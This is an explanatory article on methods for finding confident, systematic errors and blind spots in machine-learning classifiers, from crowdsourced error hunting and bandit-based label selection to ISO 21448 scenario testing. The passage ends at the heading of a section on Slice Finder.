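# Discovering unknown unknowns and systematic blind spots in learned models

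## What a confident, systematic error is

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. For example, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. Every learned model makes mistakes, and many of them are scattered, such as an error on a blurred photo or one taken from an odd angle. In a confident, systematic error, the model gets nearly every input with a certain property wrong while its confidence score is close to the maximum. The property that the failing inputs share is a factor, meaning anything about an input or a scene that a person could state, such as snow, a chest drain in an X-ray or the colour of an animal's coat. Researchers in machine learning, medical imaging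 and automated driving have built methods for finding such errors before they cause harm.

### Confidence

A classifier usually returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with its label. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) describe this score as the typical way to convey how uncertain a model is in its prediction. But the same learned arithmetic produces both the score and the label, and nothing guarantees that a label with a high score is correct. Calling a model confident means only that its score was high.

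In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the definitions that most later work uses. A known unknown is an input on which the model errs with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one on which it errs with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues let the system's designer choose the threshold between low and high confidence, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.75 is an unknown unknown if the threshold is 0.6 but a known unknown if it is 0.9.

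Their example, which they use to motivate a method for allocating a limited number of human labels, is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Coat colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model can fit its training set without using the whiskers, noses and eyes that are also in the pictures. When it is then shown a white dog, it labels it "cat" with high confidence. By the same rule, it would label a black cat "dog". A grey animal of either species might get a score near 0.5, and if the model gets that one wrong, the error is a known unknown.

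Active learning, the usual technique for improving a model with few labels, runs the model over unlabelled inputs and sends those with the lowest confidence scores to an oracle, generally a paid person, for the true answer. Suppose the pet classifier's owner has 1,000 new photographs and can afford 100 labels. Thirty photographs show grey animals with scores around 0.5, and forty show white dogs that the model calls cats with scores around 0.97. The owner would get labels for the grey animals first, then for the photographs with the next-lowest scores. The white dogs would be near the end of the queue. Starting with the highest scores would not help much either, because the white dogs are mixed in with white cats that the model classifies correctly with the same scores. Labelling the grey animals may happen to make the model rely more on noses and whiskers, but the procedure is not designed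 to do that. This is why Lakkaraju and colleagues rule out active learning for finding unknown unknowns.

A single confident error is weak evidence of a systematic problem, because even a model whose scores are accurate on average should be wrong on one in twenty predictions scored at 0.95. The white dogs are different because the model gets nearly all of them wrong for the same reason, so finding one is evidence about the rest. Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that errors caused by bias in the training data concentrate in particular regions instead of occurring at random. They also assume that the available data describe the inputs well enough to tell the failing group apart. If the search had only each animal's weight, the white dogs would be scattered among the other animals, and the search could do no better than picking photographs at random.

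### Slices, error slices and blind spots

A slice is a subset of the inputs. Some papers, including *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), reserve the word for a group whose members share an attribute. The wider sense is more useful because search methods often return groups with nothing obvious in common.

An error slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. To make that exact, let ℓ be a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In the plainest version ℓ is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, and then the expected loss is simply the error rate. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require that

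$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid S=1] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \epsilon$$

where f is the model, X an input, Y its true label, S = 1 means that the input belongs to the slice, and ε is a margin that somebody has to choose. Say the 1,000 photographs include 40 white dogs, of which the model gets 36 wrong, and it gets 48 of the other 960 wrong. The error rate is 90% on the white dogs and 8.4% overall. White dogs are an error slice for any margin below 81.6 percentage points.

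Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the inputs outside it, not with the whole dataset. In their experiments they measure accuracy and set the margin at 10 points. The two comparisons give nearly the same result for small slices. If a slice makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the whole is (1 − p) times its gap to the rest, which for the white dogs means 81.6 points against 85. The difference is larger for large slices. If a group makes up half the data and has an error rate of 14% against 2% elsewhere, its gap is 12 points under the definition in *Domino*, which passes the 10-point margin, but only 6 points under the one that Yu and colleagues use. Either way, the measurement needs labelled data that the model did not train on. Yu and colleagues point out that a deep network fits its training set almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there carry little information.

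The inequality on its own is too easy to satisfy. A slice containing every photograph the model got wrong has an error rate of 100% and passes any margin, but the developer learns nothing new from it. So Yu and colleagues also ask for a slice that is as coherent as possible, where coherence is the degree to which its members share one factor. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines a blind spot as a subset on which the classifier performs significantly worse and whose members share a human-understandable concept. For example, an error slice of white dogs is a blind spot, and the developer can act on it by collecting pictures of white dogs.

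These conditions do not involve confidence. A classifier might do badly on photographs taken at night and score them all near 0.5. This blind spot consists of known unknowns, and active learning would find it quickly. Errors that are both systematic and confident need other methods.

Photographs are stored as pixel values, with no column for attributes such as coat colour. Most of the methods therefore rely on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to each input so that inputs it treats as similar lie close together. Yu and colleagues take their embeddings from a network that others had already trained. Eyuboglu and colleagues use networks trained on inputs and text together, which place a photograph and the phrase "a white dog" in the same space. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a paradox in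 relying on embeddings. Training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variables, meaning variation that should not affect the answer, so if a model fails because of such a variable, its embedding may have discarded the information that would show what the failures have in common.

### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and distinguished three reasons why a model does badly on a slice. A subgroup may be rare in the training set, as photographs taken at night often are. The right answer may be correlated with something irrelevant to it. For example, models for detecting a collapsed lung learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they frequently made errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Or the people who labelled the training set may have made more mistakes on one subgroup than on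 others, for example if they often labelled fluffy white Pomeranians as cats.

The causes overlap in practice. White dogs were missing from the training set, an extreme case of rarity, and colour was perfectly correlated with species. The error requires both, because a model that had learned to use noses would probably still recognise a dog with an unfamiliar coat. Mislabelling is hard to detect when the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The model's predictions then match the test labels, so its measured loss on the subgroup is low and no inequality will identify the subgroup.

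Coarse labels help hide these errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. A model can perform well on average across the label but poorly on one of these subtypes. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

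### Scenario parameterization

People who test automated cars usually work with simulated scenes rather than collections of photographs. They write a scene into a simulator and run it many times, varying some parts of it. A test's scenario parameterization is the list of variables that may change, with the range of each. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) includes a section of guidance on the subject in one of its annexes.

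A small test might have an automated car follow another car that brakes hard, and vary the speed from 30 to 130 km/h, the distance from 10 to 100 metres and the rain from none to 50 mm an hour. Ten values of each give 1,000 runs, and a hundred values of each give a million. A more efficient search would skip the easy runs and concentrate on the worst ones. It might find that the car crashes at high speed and short distance in heavy rain, which would be useful to know.

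Suppose the car has another weakness. When the vehicle ahead is a car being towed tail-first, the software infers from its orientation that it will drive off the other way, and does not brake. The simulator generates every test scene as g(speed, distance, rain), where g holds everything else fixed, including that the vehicle ahead is an ordinary car driving under its own power. No values of the three variables produce a tow truck, so the test cannot reveal the failure even if it covers every combination of them. To have a chance of finding it, someone has to think of towing and add it as a fourth variable, or the test has to include scenes from another source, such as recordings of real roads.

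Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analyze software that plans a car's path on German motorways. They propose simulations at extreme values of speed, road friction, side wind, road bank and several properties of the car, combining the extremes only in pairs because the full set of combinations would be intractable. Their specification also assumes that all vehicles drive forward only and that the car itself pulls no trailer. Varying wind and friction tests neither assumption. They found a problem with the first by going through the conditions of use by hand. Cars on a motorway sometimes reverse, in a traffic jam or during a police operation, and the planner might then be unable to compute a feasible path.

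### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with vehicles in which nothing has broken. The sensors and software work as built, but the design is inadequate for some situation. One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether people know of them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting areas by number; the examples below come from the braking test.

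| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | No | 50 km/h, 80 metres, dry road |
| 2 | Known | Yes | 130 km/h, 15 metres, heavy rain, after a run has ended in a crash |
| 3 | Unknown | Yes | The towed car |
| 4 | Unknown | No | A car ahead with a mural on its tailgate, for which the system would brake properly |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their danger, which also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe the harm would be. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard provides no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set, which includes Area 3, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the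 remaining risk.

According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, one method in the standard is to look for unknown scenarios by varying the relevant scenario parameters, systematically or at random. This search can find an untried run at 113 km/h, 22 metres and 31 mm of rain, which is an unknown scenario even though all three variables are on the list. It cannot find the towed car, which is also an unknown scenario, because no variable on the list describes it. The standard's four-way division puts both in Area 3 and does not distinguish between them.

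### Unknown to the model, unknown to the engineers

In ISO 21448, "unknown" refers to people's prior knowledge of whether a scenario occurs in operation, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use the word to describe a model's score. Writers often conflate the two meanings. For example, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) illustrates the standard's unsafe and unknown situations with samples from outside the training distribution. But a team that has never collected footage of snow may know that snow lies outside its training distribution, in which case snow is not unknown in the standard's sense.

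Either sense can hold without the other. Suppose the pet classifier's developers notice the problem with white dogs and add coat colour to their test plan without changing anything else. They now know the factor, but the model still returns "cat" at 0.97, so each new white dog is still an unknown unknown. Similarly, any developer can read about chest drains, but this doesn't change any model's scores.

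In the reverse case, a detector wrongly labels a car on a tow truck as "truck", with a score of 0.40 against 0.35 for "car" and the rest split among other labels. The engineers didn't know towing was a factor, since nobody had listed it, but the low score makes the error a known unknown. Active learning therefore sends the frame to a person, who sees the tow truck and adds towing to the test plan.

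Medical imaging involves many factors that no one has listed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that checking performance by recorded attributes misses characteristics of the image signal that clinical logs leave out. Neither observation concerns the model's confidence, which could be high or low in such cases.

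Whether something is unknown in the engineers' sense also depends on whom one asks and when. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", and one manufacturer may have towing on its list years before another. A model's confident error, by contrast, remains until somebody retrains the model or moves the threshold. Both senses apply when a detector gives a towed car the wrong label with a score of 0.97 and the company has never thought about towing. The people who review low scores then never see the frame, and no simulation contains it.

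## Using people to find confident errors

A person who saw the frame of the towed car would spot the detector's error immediately. But choosing what to show people is difficult, since each check costs money and most confident predictions are correct. In one design, researchers pay people for finding inputs that fool the model. In another, an algorithm picks inputs from a stored collection and people only supply the true labels.

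### Paying people to submit errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2015) deals with models used in advertising. Companies do not want their adverts to appear beside hate speech, so a firm builds a model that gives each web page a hate score. When the model rates a hateful page as benign, the firm usually never finds out. A bank gets better feedback on its fraud model, because customers complain about charges they did not make.

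Random checks catch very few of these misses. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. Even at 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 pages would contain only about 20 hateful ones. A model that classifies 95% of pages correctly in each class would miss one of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic only works if 95% is the accuracy.) Someone would therefore have to read about 20,000 pages to find one missed hate page, and unusual forms of hate speech, such as the real case of hatred toward dwarves, are much rarer still.

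Beat the Machine asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web addresses that the model would get wrong. Workers received 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error, and trusted judges decided what each page contained. This simple version did not work well because the judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers could not tell whether they were doing well.

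The next version ran the model on each address as soon as a worker submitted it and showed the worker the result. Workers then looked for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the model flagged as hate speech. Some also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting that the model was wrong. So Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two. In one half, workers looked only for offensive pages that the model classified as benign, and the system could immediately reject any page that the model clearly classified as hate speech. The other half covered the reverse error.

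The last change tied workers' payment to the model's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the model was wrong with a confidence near 100%, and proportionally less at, say, 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the model got right but was unsure about. Unlike active learning, this payment scheme gives people a reason to look for the errors the model is most confident about.

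Attenberg and colleagues compared the results with the usual check, stratified random sampling. They divided the range of confidence scores into bins of equal width, drew the same number of pages from each, and had students label them. For hate speech, 9% of the sampled pages were errors, against 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. Workers saw the model's classification before submitting and could drop any page that was classified correctly. The 27% leaves out the dropped pages, so these percentages don't measure the cost of finding each error.

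The errors from Beat the Machine were also more severe. A quarter were pages that the model called benign with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified sample lay near the boundary between the two classes. Stratified sampling could have found more errors by drawing more low-scoring pages, but the additional errors would all have been known unknowns.

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the severe errors that workers found had anything in common or were just a collection of oddities. They trained a new model only on the pages the workers had found, to distinguish offensive pages the original model had missed from harmless pages it had wrongly flagged. If the pages had nothing in common, a model trained on some of them could not classify the rest. The new model did well, and better than one trained the same way on the stratified sample. Each of these two models did poorly on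 the other's pages, so the two procedures had found different errors.

This is decent evidence that the errors were systematic, but the payment scheme weakens it. A worker who earned 50 cents for one page had an incentive to submit more like it, because the payment did not depend on earlier submissions. A batch of near-copies would make the new model look good even if the blind spot behind them was tiny.

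Google researchers ran CATS4ML, a public competition described in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) and open until the end of April 2021. Participants searched Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, for pictures that models would misjudge on any of 24 target labels. They submitted image-label pairs, which scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The organisers wanted unmanipulated photographs because images with noise computed to fool a classifier reveal little about its everyday failures. Averaging over several models favours errors that the models share, so the results are better suited to a public test set than to diagnosing one model. According to *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, participants made 13,000 submissions, from which the organisers compiled a set of failure modes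 and a test set.

### Letting an algorithm choose what people label

The search that Lakkaraju and colleagues designed asks much less of people, who only have to give the true label of an input that an algorithm selects. It begins with one critical class, meaning a label that is costly to assign wrongly, and collects every input that the model gave that label with a score above a threshold, which they set at 0.65. If the critical class is "cat", the collection contains white dogs along with many cats that the model classified correctly. The algorithm knows nothing about how the model works or what it trained on. It can ask the oracle for a fixed number of labels, and the value of each one is

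$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{cost}(x)$$

Here o(x) is the true label, c is the critical class, and the first term is 1 if x is an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ is a weight that Lakkaraju and colleagues set at 0.2. They gave every photograph a cost of 1, so an error was worth 0.8 and a correct prediction −0.2. Longer texts had higher costs. The aim is to maximize the sum of u.

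The algorithm first divides the collection into partitions of inputs with similar features and similar scores. The model probably used the same logic on such inputs, so if one is an error, the others probably are too. Each candidate partition is a pattern, a short list of conditions on the features. A good pattern groups inputs that lie close together in features and in confidence, keeps them far from the centres of other patterns, and has few conditions. Finding the best set of patterns that covers every input is computationally intractable, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the pattern with the highest ratio of newly covered inputs to weight, where the weight combines all of these criteria. Lakkaraju and colleagues show that the result is within a factor of ln N of the best possible for N inputs. The conditions also give each partition a description that a person can read.

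The partitions do not reveal where the errors are, because the algorithm has not seen any true labels yet. It has to learn which partitions are rich in errors while spending as few labels as possible on poor ones. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm labels one random input from each partition, then repeatedly draws from the partition i with the largest value of

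$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_k n_k}{n_i}}, \qquad n_i = \sum_j w_j, \qquad \bar{u}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j w_j\, u_j$$

where j runs over the labels already drawn from partition i. The average value so far, ū, favours partitions that have paid well. The square root favours partitions with few labels, whose averages are still uncertain.

The weights w are needed because partitions shrink. A slot machine pays at the same rate all evening, but each photograph leaves its partition once somebody has labelled it, and removing an error lowers the share of errors among those that remain. Standard methods for changing payouts fade all old results at a fixed rate, even for a partition that nobody has touched. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead give label j the weight

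$$w_j = \frac{\text{inputs left in the partition now}}{\text{inputs left just after label } j}$$

This stays at 1 until the next draw from the same partition. The paper's text inverts the ratio, but this version follows its equation. The weight also falls faster in a small partition, because each draw changes the mix more, and the user doesn't have to choose a fading rate.

### A worked example

Suppose the pet classifier has labelled 35 photographs "cat" with high confidence. One partition holds 5 white dogs, another holds 20 white cats, and a third holds 10 brown animals, half of them dogs. The 10 dogs are errors. The budget is 7 labels, or 20% of the collection.

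The first three labels go to one photograph from each partition. Suppose they turn out to be a white dog (0.8), a white cat (−0.2) and a brown dog (0.8). Every n is 1, so the square root is √(2 ln 3) = 1.48 for all three partitions. The remaining choices go as follows:

| Labels so far | White dogs | White cats | Brown animals | Next photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | White dog (after a tie), an error |
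| 4 | 2.03 | 1.43 | 2.43 | Brown cat, correct |
| 5 | 2.12 | 1.55 | 1.55 | White dog, an error |
| 6 | 2.02 | 1.60 | 1.58 | White dog, an error |

After the fourth label, two white dogs have been labeled and three remain, so the first one has a weight of 3/4 and n is 1.75. The value for white dogs drops even though both were errors, because the uncertainty about that partition has shrunk. The algorithm next samples from the brown animals and happens to draw a cat. The brown dog from the third label now has a weight of 8/9, and the average for that partition falls from 0.8 to 0.27, slightly below the 0.3 that an unweighted average would give. The last two labels go to white dogs.

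The search finds five errors with seven labels, whereas random sampling would find two on average. Four of the five errors are white dogs. The search finds only one of the five brown dogs, and it might have found none with a different draw at the third label.

### Results and assumptions

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Two had 10,000 sentences each, one labelled by sentiment (positive or negative) and the other as subjective or objective, and they removed subgroups of sentences from the training data. The third had 50,000 Amazon reviews, and they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The fourth had 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and the training half contained only black dogs and non-black cats. The budget was 20% of the confident predictions in the critical class.

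The entropy of the partitions is zero if every unknown unknown falls in one partition and highest if the errors are spread evenly. It was 32 to 37% lower than when the same inputs were shuffled among partitions of the same sizes. Standard clustering did worse on all four datasets.

They evaluated the search by its regret, the gap between the total value it collected and what it would have collected by always drawing from the best partition. Their bandit rule had the lowest regret on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, a standard method with a fixed fading rate did slightly better, but only at one of the three rates they tried. The complete procedure also had lower regret than labelling at random, labelling the lowest scores first, or labelling the inputs least like the training data, which requires access to the training set. Regret is a relative measure, so it doesn't give the share of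 all unknown unknowns that the search found.

This approach assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If no feature reflected coat colour, each partition in the worked example would contain errors at roughly the overall rate of 10 in 35, and the search would be no better than a blind one. Lakkaraju and colleagues support this point with the no-free-lunch theorem, a general result about search and learning. The second assumption is demanding because the model must have ignored a feature that would have corrected it, yet that feature must be present in the data the search uses.

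### The same error many times

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this search counts every error equally. A tenth white dog counts as much as the first brown one, even though only the brown one reveals a new blind spot. Ten nearly identical errors count as much as ten that show how far a blind spot extends, and an error on a highly unusual input counts as much as one on a common type. The bandit makes this worse because it is designed to return to where it has already found errors. In one test on pet photographs, the first five errors from an ideal version of the bandit looked very much alike, mostly tabby cats near a cage.

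Bansal and Weld propose a different utility, computed over the whole test set D:

$$U = \sum_{x \in D} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \mathrm{sim}(x,q), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(x,q) = e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma}$$

S is the set of unknown unknowns found so far, c_x is the model's confidence on x, d is the distance between two inputs, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An error covers the inputs near it, and only the closest known error counts toward an input's coverage.

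In a version of the worked example with only the ten dogs, every confidence is 1, dogs of the same colour have similarity 0.9, and dogs of different colours have similarity 0.1. The first white dog contributes 1 for itself, 0.9 for each of the other four white dogs and 0.1 for each of the five brown ones, a total of 5.1. A second white dog raises only its own term, from 0.9 to 1, so it adds 0.1. Choosing a brown dog second instead adds 4.1. If the search only counted errors, both would be worth the same.

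This utility has diminishing returns, meaning that an error never adds more to a set of finds than to a subset of it. For such functions, a greedy algorithm given the locations of all the errors would get within a constant factor of the best possible result, and Bansal and Weld use it as an upper bound. Their own search lacks this information, so it estimates the probability that each input is an error, initially from the model's confidence and then from the labels in the input's cluster. It picks the input for which this probability times the expected gain is highest.

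On their reconstructions of the same four datasets, this search scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit method. It reached 61% of the upper bound on average, ranging from 48% on the pet photographs to 74% on the Amazon reviews. Bansal and Weld designed the measure that their search optimizes, so it is unsurprising that the search beat a method with a different goal. Even labelling the least confident predictions first scored higher than the bandit on this measure. The experiment shows that the search covers the data more evenly, but not that a developer learns more from the errors it finds.

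### Errors that the score already predicts

Both searches treat any error above 0.65 as a discovery. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, argue that many such errors are to be expected, since even accurate scores leave 30% of predictions at 0.7 wrong. A search could look successful just by picking inputs with scores between 0.65 and 0.75, without finding anything that the scores did not already imply. They therefore compare the number of errors found with the number expected:

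$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors among the labelled inputs}}{\sum_{q} (1 - \hat{p}_q)}$$

where p̂ is the model's score on a labelled input. SDR stands for Standardized Discovery Ratio. Fifty inputs that all score 0.9 should contain five errors. A search that finds five has a ratio of 1, and one that finds fifteen has a ratio of 3.

Bennette and colleagues reran both searches on three image datasets: pet photographs, with black cats left out of training, faces, and footwear. They first adjusted each model's scores to match its accuracy on held-out data. Then they drew 2,000 confident predictions at random, gave each search 50 labels, and repeated this 1,000 times. On the pets and footwear, both searches found errors at about the rate the scores implied (a ratio close to 1), as did random sampling. On the faces, the ratio was nearly 2 for both searches and for random sampling. The face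 photographs were in colour in training but in greyscale in testing, and the model was badly overconfident.

These results are strong evidence against the two searches, at least for images, but the features may be part of the reason. Bennette and colleagues used Bansal and Weld's released code, which measured the distance between photographs from raw pixels, a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of animal. The searches might do better on text, where the features were words.

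Bennette and colleagues propose a search for confident errors based on how easily a prediction flips. For each image, they use an existing algorithm, the Boundary Attack, to find a small change to the pixels that makes the model switch its label. They then fit a smooth curve of the typical change size at each confidence score. An image's adversarial distance is the size of its own change minus the typical size for its score, and people label the images with the lowest distances first. A dog that the model calls a cat because of its light fur still has a dark nose, so a slight change to the fur may be enough to flip the label.

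On the pet photographs, this search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and more than twice the expected rate after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which matches the bias in the training set. The ratio falls as the search continues because the easiest images to flip come first, so the method seems best when few labels are available. Labelling the images with the lowest scores finds more errors in total, but the scores predict those extra errors.

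Bennette and colleagues also found that all the searches spread their labels about equally widely, and took this as evidence that none gets stuck in one area. But they measured the distances between all labelled inputs, not just the errors, so a search could sample widely and still find only one kind of error, such as white dogs.

### When the people are wrong

All of these searches assume the oracle is always right. If a worker mislabels a white cat as a dog, the bandit records a model error that doesn't exist and requests more labels for white cats. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020) tested this in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* with oracle error rates of 5 to 30%, again on cats and dogs. At 30%, the coverage-based search found fewer than 200 unknown unknowns, while their own method found about 320.

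Their method sorts the photographs into two clusters using an existing network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and asks people to label the photographs for which the cluster and the model's label disagree. It retrains the network on the answers and repeats the comparison. The clusters probably provided a good check on the model's labels here because ImageNet includes many breeds of cat and dog, but they might be much worse for a subject that the existing network had never seen. Dong and colleagues also tried collecting several labels for each photograph, but they found fewer errors because the same budget covered only a third as many photographs.

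### Giving people more than labels to supply

Vandenhof and Law combine the two designs. They train a set of short rules to imitate the model's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" and not containing "bad" is positive. A worker sees a real review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, it is an unknown unknown and the worker reports it. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it into a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "the best thing about this film is that it ends". A worker who can't do this rejects the task.

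In tests on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, the hybrid method produced 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more utility than the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit to choose which rule to show next, but choosing rules at random worked about as well. The rules helped a lot, except on film reviews, where they imitated the model poorly. The comparison favours the hybrid in one respect, because its workers can invent new inputs while the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues can only choose from stored ones. An invented review also counts as a discovery even if no real reviewer would write it.

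Workers can easily rewrite a sentence but not a photograph, so Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, use descriptions of the photographs instead. They trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on the same classes and on aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks, which it had never seen. For each photograph the model classified confidently, they ranked the other photographs by similarity to it, once using the model's features and once using the nouns in people's captions. If the model classified an aeroplane as a bird, for example, the ranking from its features might put birds first, while the ranking from the captions might put other aeroplanes first. They added the 100 photographs whose two rankings agreed least to the training set, with labels taken from the captions, and repeated the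 process.

Adding only photographs from the three missing classes raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.83 in five rounds, while adding photographs from all six classes raised it to 0.82 in ten. The model also became less confident in its remaining errors. At first, its wrong answers on the missing classes had an average confidence of 0.785, against 0.678 for those on familiar classes. This gap disappeared after a few rounds, so unknown unknowns became known unknowns.

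About half of the test photographs belonged to classes that the model couldn't name, so even random picks would have found plenty of errors. The 100 labels per round are also only part of the human effort. Han and colleagues used existing captions, five for each photograph, but on a new dataset people would have to describe around 1,000 photographs in the first round alone. Their method found more unknown unknowns than the bandit and the coverage-based search. For budgets of up to 500 photographs, however, retraining on the coverage-based selection improved accuracy on the missing classes more, because that selection was better balanced across them.

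Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, asked people to explain errors as well as find them. Their system, Scalpel-HS, classifies photographs of rooms. It divides the photographs into partitions and gives workers one representative from each. Some workers mark the objects a person would need to see to recognise the room, such as an oven in a kitchen. Others name the objects in the areas that a saliency map highlights as most influential on the model. Comparing the two lists produces an explanation, for example that the model mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it overlooked the oven. The system then flags other confident predictions in the same partition as likely errors of the same kind.

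Sharifi Noorian and colleagues created errors with known causes by removing certain objects from some of the training photographs, so that the model would rely on the wrong ones. With 300 annotated photographs per dataset, Scalpel-HS found over 60% of the unknown unknowns with these causes on one dataset and 42% on the other. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are errors with the share of errors that it flags, was on average 31% higher than the bandit's, though the gain varied from under 3% to 64% across models, datasets and types of error. The paper claims that Scalpel-HS had the best result on every metric, but in one setting it found 53% of the errors and the bandit found 63%.

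People's descriptions of what the model should look for improved precision and recall by only about 5%. Most of the benefit of human input came from people naming what the model actually looked at, which requires access to the model's internals. The bandit method does not need that access.

### Asking whether an error belongs to a group

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) instead ask people whether errors belong together. They assume that the developer already has true labels for the data and wants to sort the errors into kinds. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, and it also got wrong whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is a move north or south, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A person confirms that the two errors belong together, and the algorithm uses this answer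 to choose the next error to show.

The algorithm trains a small classifier to predict whether an input belongs to the slice, and it asks about the inputs on which this classifier is least certain. Lakkaraju and colleagues ruled out ordinary active learning like this as a way of finding unknown unknowns. It makes sense here because it uses the slice classifier's uncertainty, so it doesn't matter whether the language model was confident in its wrong answer.

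Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on online comments labelled for toxicity, representing each comment by the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. On several slices, 2 to 10% of the slice labels were enough to get close to the accuracy from using all of them. In the best case, on a slice called "disagree" based on readers' reactions to a comment, the classifier was 85.8% accurate with 250 of the 12,504 labels, though this required careful tuning. A simpler classifier using the same activations needed 3,500 labels to reach 81%.

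Comments that mention women or Christians were easy to identify with a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each group share words. The simpler classifier barely improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices over the first 1,000 labels. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of a slice. If a slice contained a fifth of the comments, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

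The experiment also started from slices that people had already defined. Zhang and colleagues measured how efficiently a classifier can learn the boundary of a known group, which is a different problem from discovering the group. Their procedure needs some annotated members of a slice, so someone must first find a few errors and recognise that they belong together. Other methods cluster failures without human input.

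## Searching recorded attributes for weak subgroups

If a developer has a test set with the true label and a table of attributes for every input, a program can search for groups on which the model performs poorly without asking anyone. Some data already come with these attributes. For example, a bank records its customers' ages and occupations, and a test car can log the weather and the time of day. Here a slice is a conjunction of one or more attribute values, such as "snow and night", so each slice the program returns already has a readable description.

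Suppose a pedestrian detector has a test set of 10,000 pictures, each labeled with the weather (clear, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the pedestrian's size in the picture (small, medium or large). There are 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 slices with one condition, 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 with two and 18 with all three, which makes 47. We can get the same total by giving each attribute an extra "any value" option and subtracting the slice with no conditions: 4 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 47. Ten attributes with four values each give 5¹⁰ − 1, or about 9.8 million slices.

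These conjunctions form a lattice in which each slice sits below the more general slices that contain it, as "snow and night" does below both "snow" and "night". The search methods differ mainly in which parts of the lattice they skip.

### Slice Finder

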